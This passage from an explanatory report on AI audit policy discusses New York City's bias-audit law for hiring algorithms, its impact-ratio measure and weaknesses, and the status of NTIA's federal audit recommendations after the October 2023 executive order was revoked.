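In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe collecting and analysing audits under the law and then building software to help employers comply. They work for Eticas, an audit company, so they have a commercial interest in such laws. Still, their product is a small piece of evidence for NTIA's view that requirements help an audit industry grow. It also shows how a legal minimum can become a routine calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino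 found problems with the law's measures, the reliability of the data and the demographic groups that audits include.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the earlier lending example, Model 1 had an impact ratio of 0.70. The ratio measures the gap between groups, but it doesn't show whether the developer could have built an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

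The city's rules leave much of the rest to auditors or standards bodies. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), this includes how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if the choice is made public. Two auditors who follow the rules could therefore report different ratios for the same tool, such as 0.70 and 0.85, because they examined different periods.

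These weaknesses are in the law's design and do not prove that mandatory audits fail. A federal agency could avoid some of them by specifying which data an audit must include and what result requires action. Employer compliance and city enforcement are separate questions, and an agency copying New York's approach would need to examine both. Lucas Wright and colleagues studied compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024).

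### After January 2025

NTIA presented its recommendations as a follow-up to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology work on AI testing that NTIA wanted to use in its audit guidelines. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the presidential policy on which the recommendations were based. The revocation did not end any duty to have AI systems audited, because NTIA's report had not created one.

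Agencies could still require audits under their existing powers, and Congress could give them new powers. It is unclear whether any federal requirement of the kind NTIA recommended existed by late 2026. The outlook is worse for audits for unequal effects on racial groups, because President Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact left agencies with much less reason to make companies measure those effects.
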